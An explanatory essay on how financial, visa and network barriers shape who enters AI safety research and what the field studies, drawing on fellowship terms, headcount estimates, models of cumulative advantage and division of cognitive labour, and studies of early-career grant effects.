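# How entry barriers shape who does AI safety research and what gets studied

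## How people enter AI safety research and what counts as a barrier

AI safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some technical researchers train models to follow human intentions, test them for dangerous abilities and build monitors to catch misbehaving systems. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. The rest of the field works on governance, which covers standards and audits for AI companies, liability law, controls on computing hardware and agreements between states. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists about two dozen such approaches, from training methods to a pause on building larger models.

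People in the field disagree about what it includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. They favour the broadest, which includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, such as work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. A narrower definition covers only catastrophic harm from future systems. Some writers instead treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical work and many policy proposals. A university researcher who studies biased hiring software is already in the field under the broad definition but would still have to enter it under the one limited to catastrophic harm. The choice of definition therefore affects any study of entry, including its estimates of how many people work in the field and how varied their work is.

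Most AI safety researchers work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that these organisations had about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 were technical and 500 were non-technical. McAleese used a search engine and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the staff of each from its website. He estimated that the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50 technical AI safety workers, the AI company Anthropic 40, the testing nonprofit METR 31 and Google DeepMind 30. His estimates for university groups add up to roughly 130.

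Readers who work in the field told McAleese that the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, estimated that his group had about 18 technical workers, while the table lists 10. He added that many academics do safety work without calling it that, and that the list left out Chinese groups. The company figures also look low. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta total 90 technical staff, and the governance table omits Anthropic. At least one entry may be too high, since a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. 80,000 Hours uses a looser definition of the work and puts the total at a few thousand. McAleese accepted that his figure measures employment at AI safety organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of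 what organisations have published about hiring, found no reliable estimate for 2026.

The field began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many of today's researchers say his writing drew them in. Discussion grew on web forums such as LessWrong. Much of the funding and career advice came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path of those years, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company. Until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as the Montreal professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.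 That has changed. Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, AI companies built their own safety teams, and students now enter the field in large numbers. Much of the philanthropic money still comes from one source, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder.

### The usual route in

People entering technical AI safety research usually start with a short online course, often one from the nonprofit BlueDot Impact. Those who lack the engineering skills then take a bootcamp such as ARENA, which spends a month on programming with neural networks and also puts its material online for self-study. Some also do a part-time, unpaid project with a remote mentor. The next step is a fellowship, which offers several months of paid, mentored research and is the usual way into the field. After that, people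 look for a job or for a grant to work independently.

MATS (2026), a fellowship that has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, along with a private room, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. The first application takes an hour or two. Candidates who pass that stage then go through some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor. MATS says its ideal applicant knows the contents of a BlueDot course and has done research, generally at postgraduate level, but it encourages people who don't meet this description to apply. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a paid extension of six to twelve months. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week in the United States. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London, with a stipend of £6,000 or £8,000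 and £2,000 towards housing for fellows who live elsewhere. Many programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants, by Zurek's count.

Routes into other kinds of work are less established. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance. Governance jobs often tie people to Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. Managers and organisers have few programmes to apply to, and Zurek concludes that personal connections are their most promising way in. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a separate route for senior people, inviting professors, company founders and experienced engineers to apply for placements of six weeks to six months. The placements pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and require no background in machine learning.

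### Two applicants

Ruth and Joseph are hypothetical programmers of equal ability, and both have some university research experience. Ruth lives in Oakland and has enough savings for a year. Joseph lives in Kampala and supports two children and his mother on his salary. Oakland is in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is one of the field's two main hubs, or city regions that contain much of its work and social life. The other is London.

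The online course is the same for Ruth and Joseph. At the bootcamp stage, Ruth can leave her job for a month, while Joseph keeps his and works through the same material at night. Both then wait for a fellowship to open. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) points out that programmes recruit once or twice a year and have short application windows, so failing or missing a round can mean a delay of months. Ruth can use those months for a research project that will strengthen her next application.

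Ruth and Joseph each spend two hours on the forms, but their references differ. Ruth has met researchers at talks and dinners, and one of them will vouch for her. Joseph's referees are a lecturer and an employer whom the gatekeeper, the person who decides on admission, hiring or funding, doesn't know. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for his research group Dovetail, told Transformer, "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier." He was referring to his own time and didn't criticise the ability of strangers. Contacts can therefore matter even to a gatekeeper who has no wish to favour friends.

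Where people live affects their entry most plainly through the right to work. MATS accepts all nationalities, and the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for people who cannot get an American visa. Joseph cannot join Anthropic's fellowship, because fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and the company does not sponsor visas for them. It does sponsor visas for permanent staff, so Joseph could get help with a visa for a job there, but not for the fellowship that often leads to one. More than 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer.

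Suppose MATS admits him. The stipend, $5,000 a month in the autumn 2026 round, is far more than most jobs in Kampala pay. But he must resign from a steady job for ten weeks of research, leave his family behind (the programme houses fellows, in private rooms) and accept that he may get neither an extension nor a job afterwards. Ruth takes the same risk, but she has a year's rent saved and possible employers a train ride away. A job afterwards may also mean moving permanently, since most full-time research roles at Anthropic require relocation to San Francisco.

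So in practice the route has financial, geographic and network prerequisites, meaning money, a suitable place of residence or visa, and personal contacts. How many people are in Joseph's position is a separate question. About half of MATS fellows are international, so being a foreign national does not by itself rule someone out, although some of those fellows may already have lived in a hub when they applied.

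### Barriers, fair criteria, self-selection and shortage

An entry barrier is a requirement that keeps out people who would have done the work just as well as the people it admits. A strict requirement is therefore not always a barrier. For example, a coding test is a fair criterion for a programming job if only weak programmers fail it.

Many requirements partly reflect what the work needs and partly act as barriers. A reference from a well-known researcher is informative about a candidate, but only people who have met such a researcher can get one. Living in Washington is nearly essential for someone whose work depends on knowing officials, but it would be much harder to justify as a condition for running experiments on openly available models. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public services, and they may work remotely within the three permitted countries. This suggests that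 the work permit rule has more to do with employment law than with the research.

According to Zurek, even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, so every selective programme turns away able people by chance. The field loses researchers through these errors, but they don't favour any particular kind of person. Requirements for money, residence and personal connections matter more here because they affect which kinds of people enter the field.

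Some people never apply because they do not want to work on AI safety. A physicist who finds the arguments about AI catastrophe unconvincing has chosen other work, and a higher stipend would probably not bring her in. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to regard the field with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". This self-selection is easy to confuse with a barrier that stops people before they apply. A parent who reads the terms of a fellowship and does not apply because he cannot leave his children has met such a barrier, but he is as absent from the records of rejected applicants as the physicist is.

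A shortage of jobs can also look like a barrier. When a hundred able people want five jobs, ninety-five go without, however fair the procedure, and dropping an unfair requirement changes who gets the jobs but not how many there are. The evidence in AI safety is mixed. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the entire field on McAleese's 2025 count, and describes employers who are short of senior researchers to supervise juniors. This suggests a shortage of jobs. But she also reports that many fellowships leave places unfilled, which a lack of places cannot explain. Either too few applicants are good enough or the programmes fail to recognise those who are. Her evidence for the unfilled places was her own unpublished research, and she had been around the field for only four months when she wrote.

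### Two claims and their rivals

Complaints about the field's insularity tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that the prerequisites change who enters. The second is that who enters changes what the field studies, and in particular that a uniform set of entrants narrows the research, meaning that its questions, methods or assumptions become less varied. Within a few lines, Transformer moves from describing a "small, homogeneous community" to describing research that gathers in a few clusters.

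Entry barriers can affect who does AI safety research without affecting what gets studied. Junior researchers seldom choose their subjects freely. Anthropic's mentors lead projects in a short list of areas, and at MATS most fellows settle on a project together with a mentor. If senior people set the research agenda, the connected set of questions and methods that a group pursues over time, then Joseph in Ruth's place would have studied much the same things. For barriers to affect what gets studied, newcomers must arrive with different questions and still be pursuing them once they have the standing to choose. Cumulative advantage, the process by which an early gain raises the chance of later gains, could connect who enters to what gets studied, since some of this year's fellows will be mentors and gatekeepers in a few years.

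A programme could test whether entry barriers shape who does AI safety research by dropping a requirement and recording who then gets in. Comparing applicants just above an admission cut-off with otherwise similar applicants just below it can show how much admission itself changes a career. It is harder to test whether barriers also shape what gets studied, because that requires a change in the people while employers, funding and tools stay the same.

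The field's effort is almost certainly uneven. McAleese's table lists about 120 people at active organisations under interpretability and 8 under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The table overstates the gap because it gives each organisation a single label and so counts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability. But the unevenness can have causes unrelated to who gets into the field.

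Employers hire for the work they want and decide which results are published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Employers' demand may also determine the mix of people who do the research. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a job advertisement from late 2026, seeks philosophers, economists, lawyers and cognitive scientists to test and improve how the company's models reason in their subjects. Anthropic chose the disciplines and the purpose, but it asks the fellows to identify the open problems in their fields.

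Funders' priorities could have the same effect on nonprofits and universities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge in mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to trace a model's internal computation in detail, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". This is a critic's explanation, since he thinks the approach is misguided, but it doesn't depend on who enters the field.

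Limited access to models may be another barrier. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and outsiders can use the leading ones only as finished products. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on these models. This belief may influence people more than the actual difference in access does, because some company employees report having little more access than academics.

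Popular topics may also deserve their popularity. Researchers can be expected to focus on a productive method for a while, whatever their backgrounds, and to move on when the results disappoint. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This change came from an employer and didn't depend on different people entering the field.

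## Theory: how early advantages grow and how selection can narrow research

Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied how success leads to more success, mostly among scientists. Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. One chemist noticed that readers of his joint papers remembered his name and forgot the others. Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He gave weight to the laureates' testimony because they benefited from the pattern they described.

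Reputation also affects what scientists read and accept. A committee of the British Association once turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Merton saw some good in relying on reputation, since scientists cannot read everything and a famous name helps a sound idea spread. But it can also leave an unknown author's work unread for years, as happened with Mendel's work on heredity.

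Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton turned from credit to opportunity. He argued that cumulative advantage widens the gaps between scientists until something stops it. He cited a study by Stephen Cole in which little-known physicists' new work spread faster if they belonged to a highly rated department. Merton also speculated about what limits these gaps. Talented people may leave a department that has many eminent scientists, poorer universities can outbid rich ones in a few chosen subjects, and governments sometimes deliberately spread funding more widely.

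Merton worried most about people who develop late. A well-off student who does badly at first usually stays in education long enough for someone to notice him, while a poor student drops out. In one sample of 120 university physicists, 30 had started slowly, and five of those later became highly productive. Merton said this could be called "only" five or "as many as" 17%. The sample excludes slow starters who left physics, so it cannot show how many of them would have done well had they stayed.

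People use the term cumulative advantage loosely. The sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich separate a strict form, in which what a person already has determines how fast they gain more, from a lasting difference between groups that does not compound. Suppose Ruth, the programmer in Oakland, starts with ten useful contacts and Joseph, in Kampala, with five. If contacts introduce further contacts and both totals double every two years, then after four years she has 40 and he has 20. Bask and Bask (2015) point out in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* that the distance between two people can grow even while both are gaining. If Ruth and Joseph each meet five new people a year instead, she stays five ahead. The distinction matters for policy because five extra contacts at the start would have prevented the whole of the growing gap, but early help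 does much less for someone who meets a new obstacle at every stage.

### Unequal results from equal starts

Pólya's urn, a thought experiment, shows that strict cumulative advantage can arise without any difference in ability. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red ball and one black ball, returns it, adds another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Red and black are equally likely on the first draw. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads from a fair coin.

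After *n* draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely. The urn holds 2 balls at the first draw, 3 at the second and *n* + 1 at the last, so the denominators multiply to (*n* + 1)! for any order of draws. If *k* of the draws are red and *n* − *k* are black, the reds contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, *k* and the blacks 1, 2, …, *n* − *k*, whatever the order. Each such order therefore has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) of these orders, so the probability of drawing exactly *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is.

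In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, but in 100 draws from the urn, the number of reds falls in that range only about 21% of the time. In half of all very long runs, one colour ends with more than three-quarters of the balls. Most of this imbalance comes from the early draws. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while a draw from an urn with fifty of each colour moves it by half a percentage point. If the colours stand for two equally able researchers, and each ball for a past success that helps to win the next, someone who meets them late in their careers may well see a large, stable difference and put it down to ability.

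Luck matters less when both sides already have a record. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, red's final share is between 30% and 70% more than nine times in ten. Under this model, decisions about beginners are therefore the most worrying.

In Pólya's urn, each failure (a black ball) makes the next success (a red ball) less likely. In 1976 the historian of science Derek Price argued in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that much of science doesn't work this way, because not publishing a paper doesn't reduce the chance of later success. His urn gains a red ball after each red and nothing after a black. If 60 identical beginners each draw from their own urn until their first black, on average 30 finish with no successes, 10 with one, 5 with two, 3 with three and 2 with four. The other ten have at least five, and on average one reaches 59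 or more. Out of *N* beginners, an average of *N*/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) finish with exactly *n* successes. Price showed that a broader version of the process produces the lopsided pattern that people had already found in counts of papers and citations. A rejected fellowship application resembles Price's black ball if later programmes never learn of it.

Talent could have produced the same figures. Suppose each of Pólya's urns is replaced by a biased coin whose chance of landing red was set beforehand at a random value between 0 and 1. Every sequence of results is then exactly as probable as it was with the urn, so the results cannot show which process produced them. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) prove in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* that for any model in which talent explains careers, there is a model of cumulative advantage that makes the same predictions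 over time, and vice versa. If former fellows of a programme go on to better careers than rejected applicants, that alone cannot show that the fellowship helped them. Showing this requires cases in which chance, or something close to it, decided who succeeded early, as in studies of early grants.

### A chain of gates

Lynn and Espy's *Cumulative advantage* lists five mechanisms that could each make early advantages grow without the others: unequal starting resources, constraints that the system imposes, an audience's judgements, self-selection and randomness. For someone entering a field, savings are a starting resource, visa rules are a constraint, and a gatekeeper who trusts familiar names is an audience.

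Small disadvantages of this sort compound when people have to pass several gates. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each try to enter AI safety research through a course, a bootcamp, a fellowship and a job application. If half of the first group passes each gate, its numbers fall to 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and finally 625. If 40% of the second group passes each gate, its numbers fall to 4,000, 1,600, 640 and 256. The second group's pass rate is 80% of the first group's at each gate, but only about 41% across all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Someone who looked at a single gate would see pass rates of 50% and 40% and might consider the gap small.

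Nobody in this example gains from earlier success, so it shows a lasting difference between groups rather than strict cumulative advantage. Removing the penalty at one gate raises the second group from 41% to 51% of the first group's rate. The calculation assumes that people who pass one gate are equally disadvantaged at the next, which will often be false. For example, a lack of savings matters less once someone has a stipend. If an early gate holds one group to a higher standard, those who get through will also be more able on average and may do better than others later.

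### Gatekeepers who favour an opinion

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose that half of a field's applicants hold view A and half hold view B, and that gatekeepers at each gate admit A's supporters at twice the rate of B's. The ratio of A's supporters to B's doubles at each gate, so A's supporters make up 67% of the pool after one gate, 80% after two and 89% after three. If gatekeepers admitted A's supporters at only 1.2 times the rate of B's, A's share would still reach 63% after three gates. If 80% of applicants held view A, a twofold preference would raise that share to 97% after three gates.

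Gatekeepers can have such a preference without disliking B. They may find a familiar argument easier to judge, or rely on referees who share their assumptions.

Some of the people gatekeepers admit become gatekeepers themselves, so Pólya's urn applies here too. Drawing a ball means picking a gatekeeper at random, and adding a ball of the same colour means that gatekeeper admits someone who agrees with him. If a field starts with one founder of each view, every final balance is equally likely, from almost all A to almost all B, so the result would not be evidence of which view was right. A field with a larger and more mixed group of founders would stay closer to its original balance.

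In practice people change their minds, and evidence can push a whole field towards A regardless of who got in. Selecting people who believe A may also select for good judgement, as when a geology department turns down someone who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old. Requirements for money, visas or contacts narrow opinion only if people's views vary with their means, their country or their acquaintances. Contacts seem most likely to have this effect, because people often form their views and meet their contacts in the same conversations.

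### When a uniform group does worse research

Philosophers of science have used idealised models to ask whether a field suffers when its members all take the same approach. In a standard example from *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), chemists have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all agree that method I is more likely to work, so each sensibly chooses it. If only method II works, they never find the structure.

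Kitcher supposes that a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's maximum chance of success and *k* measures how quickly adding workers raises the chance toward *p*. If *N* workers are split between methods I and II, whose maximum chances are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the best number to put on method I is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*). Some should work on method II whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. For example, with 20 chemists, *k* = 0.2, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the chance of success is 59% if everyone works on method I and 79% if twelve work on method I and eight on method II.

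Chemists acting selfishly can achieve most of this improvement. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then gives each chemist a smaller chance of the prize, so some switch. With the same numbers, 15 chemists end up using one method and 5 the other, and the community's chance of success is 76%.

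Kitcher's chemists have the same abilities and the same opinion of both methods, but they still divide the work if the rewards are right. A field of very similar people could therefore study a wide range of things, and differences between researchers would not necessarily stop them from all pursuing the same prize. The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the chemists know each method's odds of success and can recognise a correct answer. AI safety researchers often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, since a test that finds no dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that a model is safe.

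With made-up values of *k*, the formula gives a rough idea of how unevenly a field should spread its people. McAleese counts about 120 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations. If *k* were 0.02 for both, one more person would add more to interpretability only if its best chance of success were over nine times that of agent foundations. If *k* were 0.005, it would need to be only about 1.8 times as high. Nobody has measured *k* for either subject, so the uneven headcounts alone cannot show that the field has spread its people badly.

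In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between known methods, but real scientists often have to discover which approaches are any good. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated this discovery as a search of a map. Each of the map's 10,201 squares represents one approach to a topic, and the square's height represents how important that approach's findings would be. The map is mostly flat, with two hills. Some of the simulated scientists ignore one another and climb wherever the ground rises, while followers prefer squares that someone has already visited and mavericks avoid them.

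Ten independent climbers reached both summits in 95 of 100 runs. Ten followers never did, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17% of the squares on the hills, while 400 independent climbers explored 24% in half the time. Mavericks did far better than either group, and adding some to a group of followers made the followers more productive. But the model assumes that research uses no resources, so a maverick loses nothing from an unproductive year. It also assumes that all scientists agree on which findings matter.

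The philosopher Johanna Thoma corrected Weisberg and Muldoon's model in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015). She argued that a community made up entirely of mavericks seemed to do best in their model because scientists could see and move to only the eight squares around them. In her version, scientists know more about each other's work and can take up quite different projects. A mixture of people who explore new areas and people who build on existing work then does better than either kind alone, unless scientists are too badly informed or too inflexible. A field that admits unusual people but trains them all in one method might therefore gain little from them.

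Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, found that a community can agree too quickly. In the model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), scientists choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, shares the results with her contacts and updates her beliefs. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. With fewer links between scientists, those results spread more slowly and some scientists keep testing the method. Stubborn initial beliefs have a similar effect. Zollman's example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors largely abandoned after a negative study in 1954 but which turned out to be right. But diversity helps only if it is temporary. When scientists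 have few links and are also very stubborn, they keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried many more settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, with few scientists, small samples and two methods of nearly equal quality. When the problem is easier, well-connected communities are about as accurate and reach agreement sooner. AI safety research is small, and many of its questions are hard to test, so it may meet some of these conditions. If so, its close social ties are a risk. But limiting communication helps in Zollman's model because it slows agreement, and a field could also do that by funding unpopular work for longer.

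Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument that varied groups solve problems better, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 points in a ring, gave each a random value up to 100, and had simulated problem solvers search for high values. Each solver had a short list of step sizes and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average of about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten who did best alone. The top ten used similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

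Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. The "best" team consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The theorem also assumes that some solver can improve on each sticking point, and the random team is large enough to include those solvers. Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefit of randomness, not diversity. The simulation's result also depends on the random values on the ring, which make skill in one place no guide to skill in another. When Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) used smoother problems, on which a good method tends to work throughout, teams of the best solvers often won. Varied teams are thus most useful where expertise carries over poorly from one problem to the next.

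### When concentration is the better choice

A small field may do best to put everyone on one agenda. If the earlier example had three chemists instead of 20, the best plan would be for all three to use method I. Their chance of success would be 27%, and moving one to method II would cut it to 25%.

Some methods also need many people before they produce much. Kitcher models this with a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If each method can reach its full potential with less than half of the workforce, the community should staff both. If a method needs the entire workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should join the more promising one. In that case, if the methods' best chances of success are 0.6 and 0.3, as before, an even split would succeed 45% of the time and full concentration 60%.

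Time pressure also favours concentration. Kitcher considers two rival theories with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true. A community that puts everyone on one theory gains *u*₁ if that theory is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. A community that divides its people between the theories has a probability *p* of settling which is true, and gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if it does. Dividing is better when *pu*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If the probabilities are 55% and 45% and *p* is one half, *u*₂ has to be more than a fifth of *u*₁. A long delay in settling the question could reduce *u*₂ below that level. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two years therefore has more reason to back the theory that currently looks likelier than someone who expects them in thirty, even if they agree about the evidence.

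The need for a critical mass also limits what wider entry can do by itself. A newcomer who brings a neglected method to a field may achieve nothing alone, so it is sensible for them to join the popular agenda. Kitcher's solution was to rely on the head of a laboratory, who can move a whole group to a neglected method at once. In AI safety, funders and research directors have that power, unlike most fellowship applicants.

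## Experiments on early success, referrals and unequal access in science

To separate luck from talent, researchers have studied cases where something close to chance decided who succeeded. Many compare grant applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Others have run experiments that randomly varied who saw an author's name or who met whom.

### Early grants

The Dutch research council awards Veni grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate, strictly in order of score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used just over 4,000 proposals from 2002 to 2008 to compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the narrow winners, 26% went on to win a mid-career grant, against 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in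 later Dutch and European grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 each, excluding the Veni grant itself. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers. Applicants with adjacent ranks elsewhere in the ranking showed no such gaps in later funding, so small differences in ability are an unlikely explanation.

Publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off between narrow losers and narrow winners, either before or after the competition. Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant (40% did, compared with 59% of narrow winners), even though most of them had stayed in academia and in the Netherlands.

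By a rough estimate, the narrow losers' lower application rate explains less than a third of the gap in mid-career grants. Among those who applied, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap arose because earlier winners did better once they applied. Reviewers may have given them credit for the first grant, or the grant may have given them time to write a stronger proposal, but Bol and colleagues could not tell which.

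Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes in Canada, Britain, Austria and Luxembourg. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller. 20% of narrow winners later received funding, compared with 18% of narrow losers. Among all applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers did, so most of the raw gap came from differences that existed before the first decision. Most of these programmes have no strict cut-off, so the team had to estimate one, which makes the comparison weaker than the Dutch one.

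The two teams also disagree about the cause. Traag and colleagues found that earlier winners applied more often but did not reliably get better review scores. In their model, an applicant of average quality has a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Both teams recommend that funders tell narrow losers how close they came, which costs almost nothing and might stop good applicants from concluding they have no chance.

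### Whether rejection can help

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also ranks its applicants by score. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed 561 junior scientists who narrowly won its standard research grant between 1990 and 2005 and 623 who narrowly missed it. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The two groups matched beforehand on all eleven characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

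A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But those who stayed did better than the narrow winners. Over the first five years, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person, but 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near-miss group did this with about $290,000 less NIH funding per person.

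The output lost when near misses leave roughly cancels the gain among those who stay. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners stay active, compared with 68 of every 100 near misses. If each remaining near miss produces 21% more highly cited papers, those 68 people produce about as many as 82 active narrow winners would. This calculation understates the output of people who left by assuming they produce nothing, but it shows why a better record among those who stay is a poor argument for rejecting more people, a conclusion Wang and colleagues also warn against.

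Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because rejection had driven out the weaker scientists. They removed narrow winners with few highly cited papers from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better, and the researchers concluded that rejection had probably taught them something or made them work harder.

Traag and colleagues are not persuaded. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, 30 people in each group are highly cited, and rejection changes nobody's work. Half of the winners apply again regardless of their record, so 50 return, 15 of them highly cited. Near misses apply again only if they are highly cited, so 30 return. To equalize the groups, a researcher removes the 20 least cited winners. Now 15 of the 30 remaining winners are highly cited, compared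 with all 30 near misses, so the near misses still look twice as successful.

Traag and colleagues found the same advantage for near misses as Wang's team when they looked only at people who applied again. When they also included people who never reapplied, citation rates after the first decision were about equal. Over ten years, the advantage did not appear at any of the six funders. The journal eLife published referee reports alongside *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, and one referee pointed out that even the five-year result seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

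Dropout is therefore the better explanation for those six funders. The American case is less settled, because the NIH was not among the six and Wang and colleagues got the same result when they included all the scientists who kept publishing, whether or not they applied to the NIH again. They also found that near misses had only a weak tendency to move into fashionable topics, which did not explain the difference in citations.

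Money may also help some winners more than others. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 finalists who received nothing. There was no sharp cut-off between the two groups, so they weighted them to match on age, publication record and other measured traits, but unmeasured differences may remain. The winners later raised more research money but did not publish more. Winning was associated with more citations for women but not for men, though the difference between the sexes is only borderline significant by the study's own standard errors. Of the 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during their award, while no man mentioned a career break for family reasons. The women valued the protected time the awards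 gave them, which suggests that funding may be most helpful to people with other demands on their time.

### Famous names

A grant brings both money and prestige, so studies of grants cannot easily isolate the effect of prestige. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators, an honour that comes with a large research budget. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) examines only articles that these scientists had published before their appointment, so the budget could not have improved them. It pairs 3,636 such articles with others from the same journal and year that had attracted citations at the same pace. The matching articles were by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not this appointment.

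When the study came out in a journal in 2014, MIT News reported that the new investigators' old articles received about 12% more citations than expected after the appointment. In the 2012 version of the study, nearly all of the gain went to recent work. Articles published the year before the appointment received 24 more citations over ten years than the matching articles, which averaged 68. Articles at least three years old received no extra citations.

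The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for articles that covered new subjects or drew on several fields, and for authors who had been less well known. Readers seem to rely on an author's reputation when they have little else to judge by.

Comparing prize winners with similar people who did not win can exaggerate the effect of a prize. When Azoulay and colleagues matched scientists and looked at their later articles, the prize seemed to have a large effect, but more than a third of it disappeared when they also matched the articles by journal. A comparison of former fellows with rejected applicants who had similar CVs could exaggerate the value of a fellowship in the same way.

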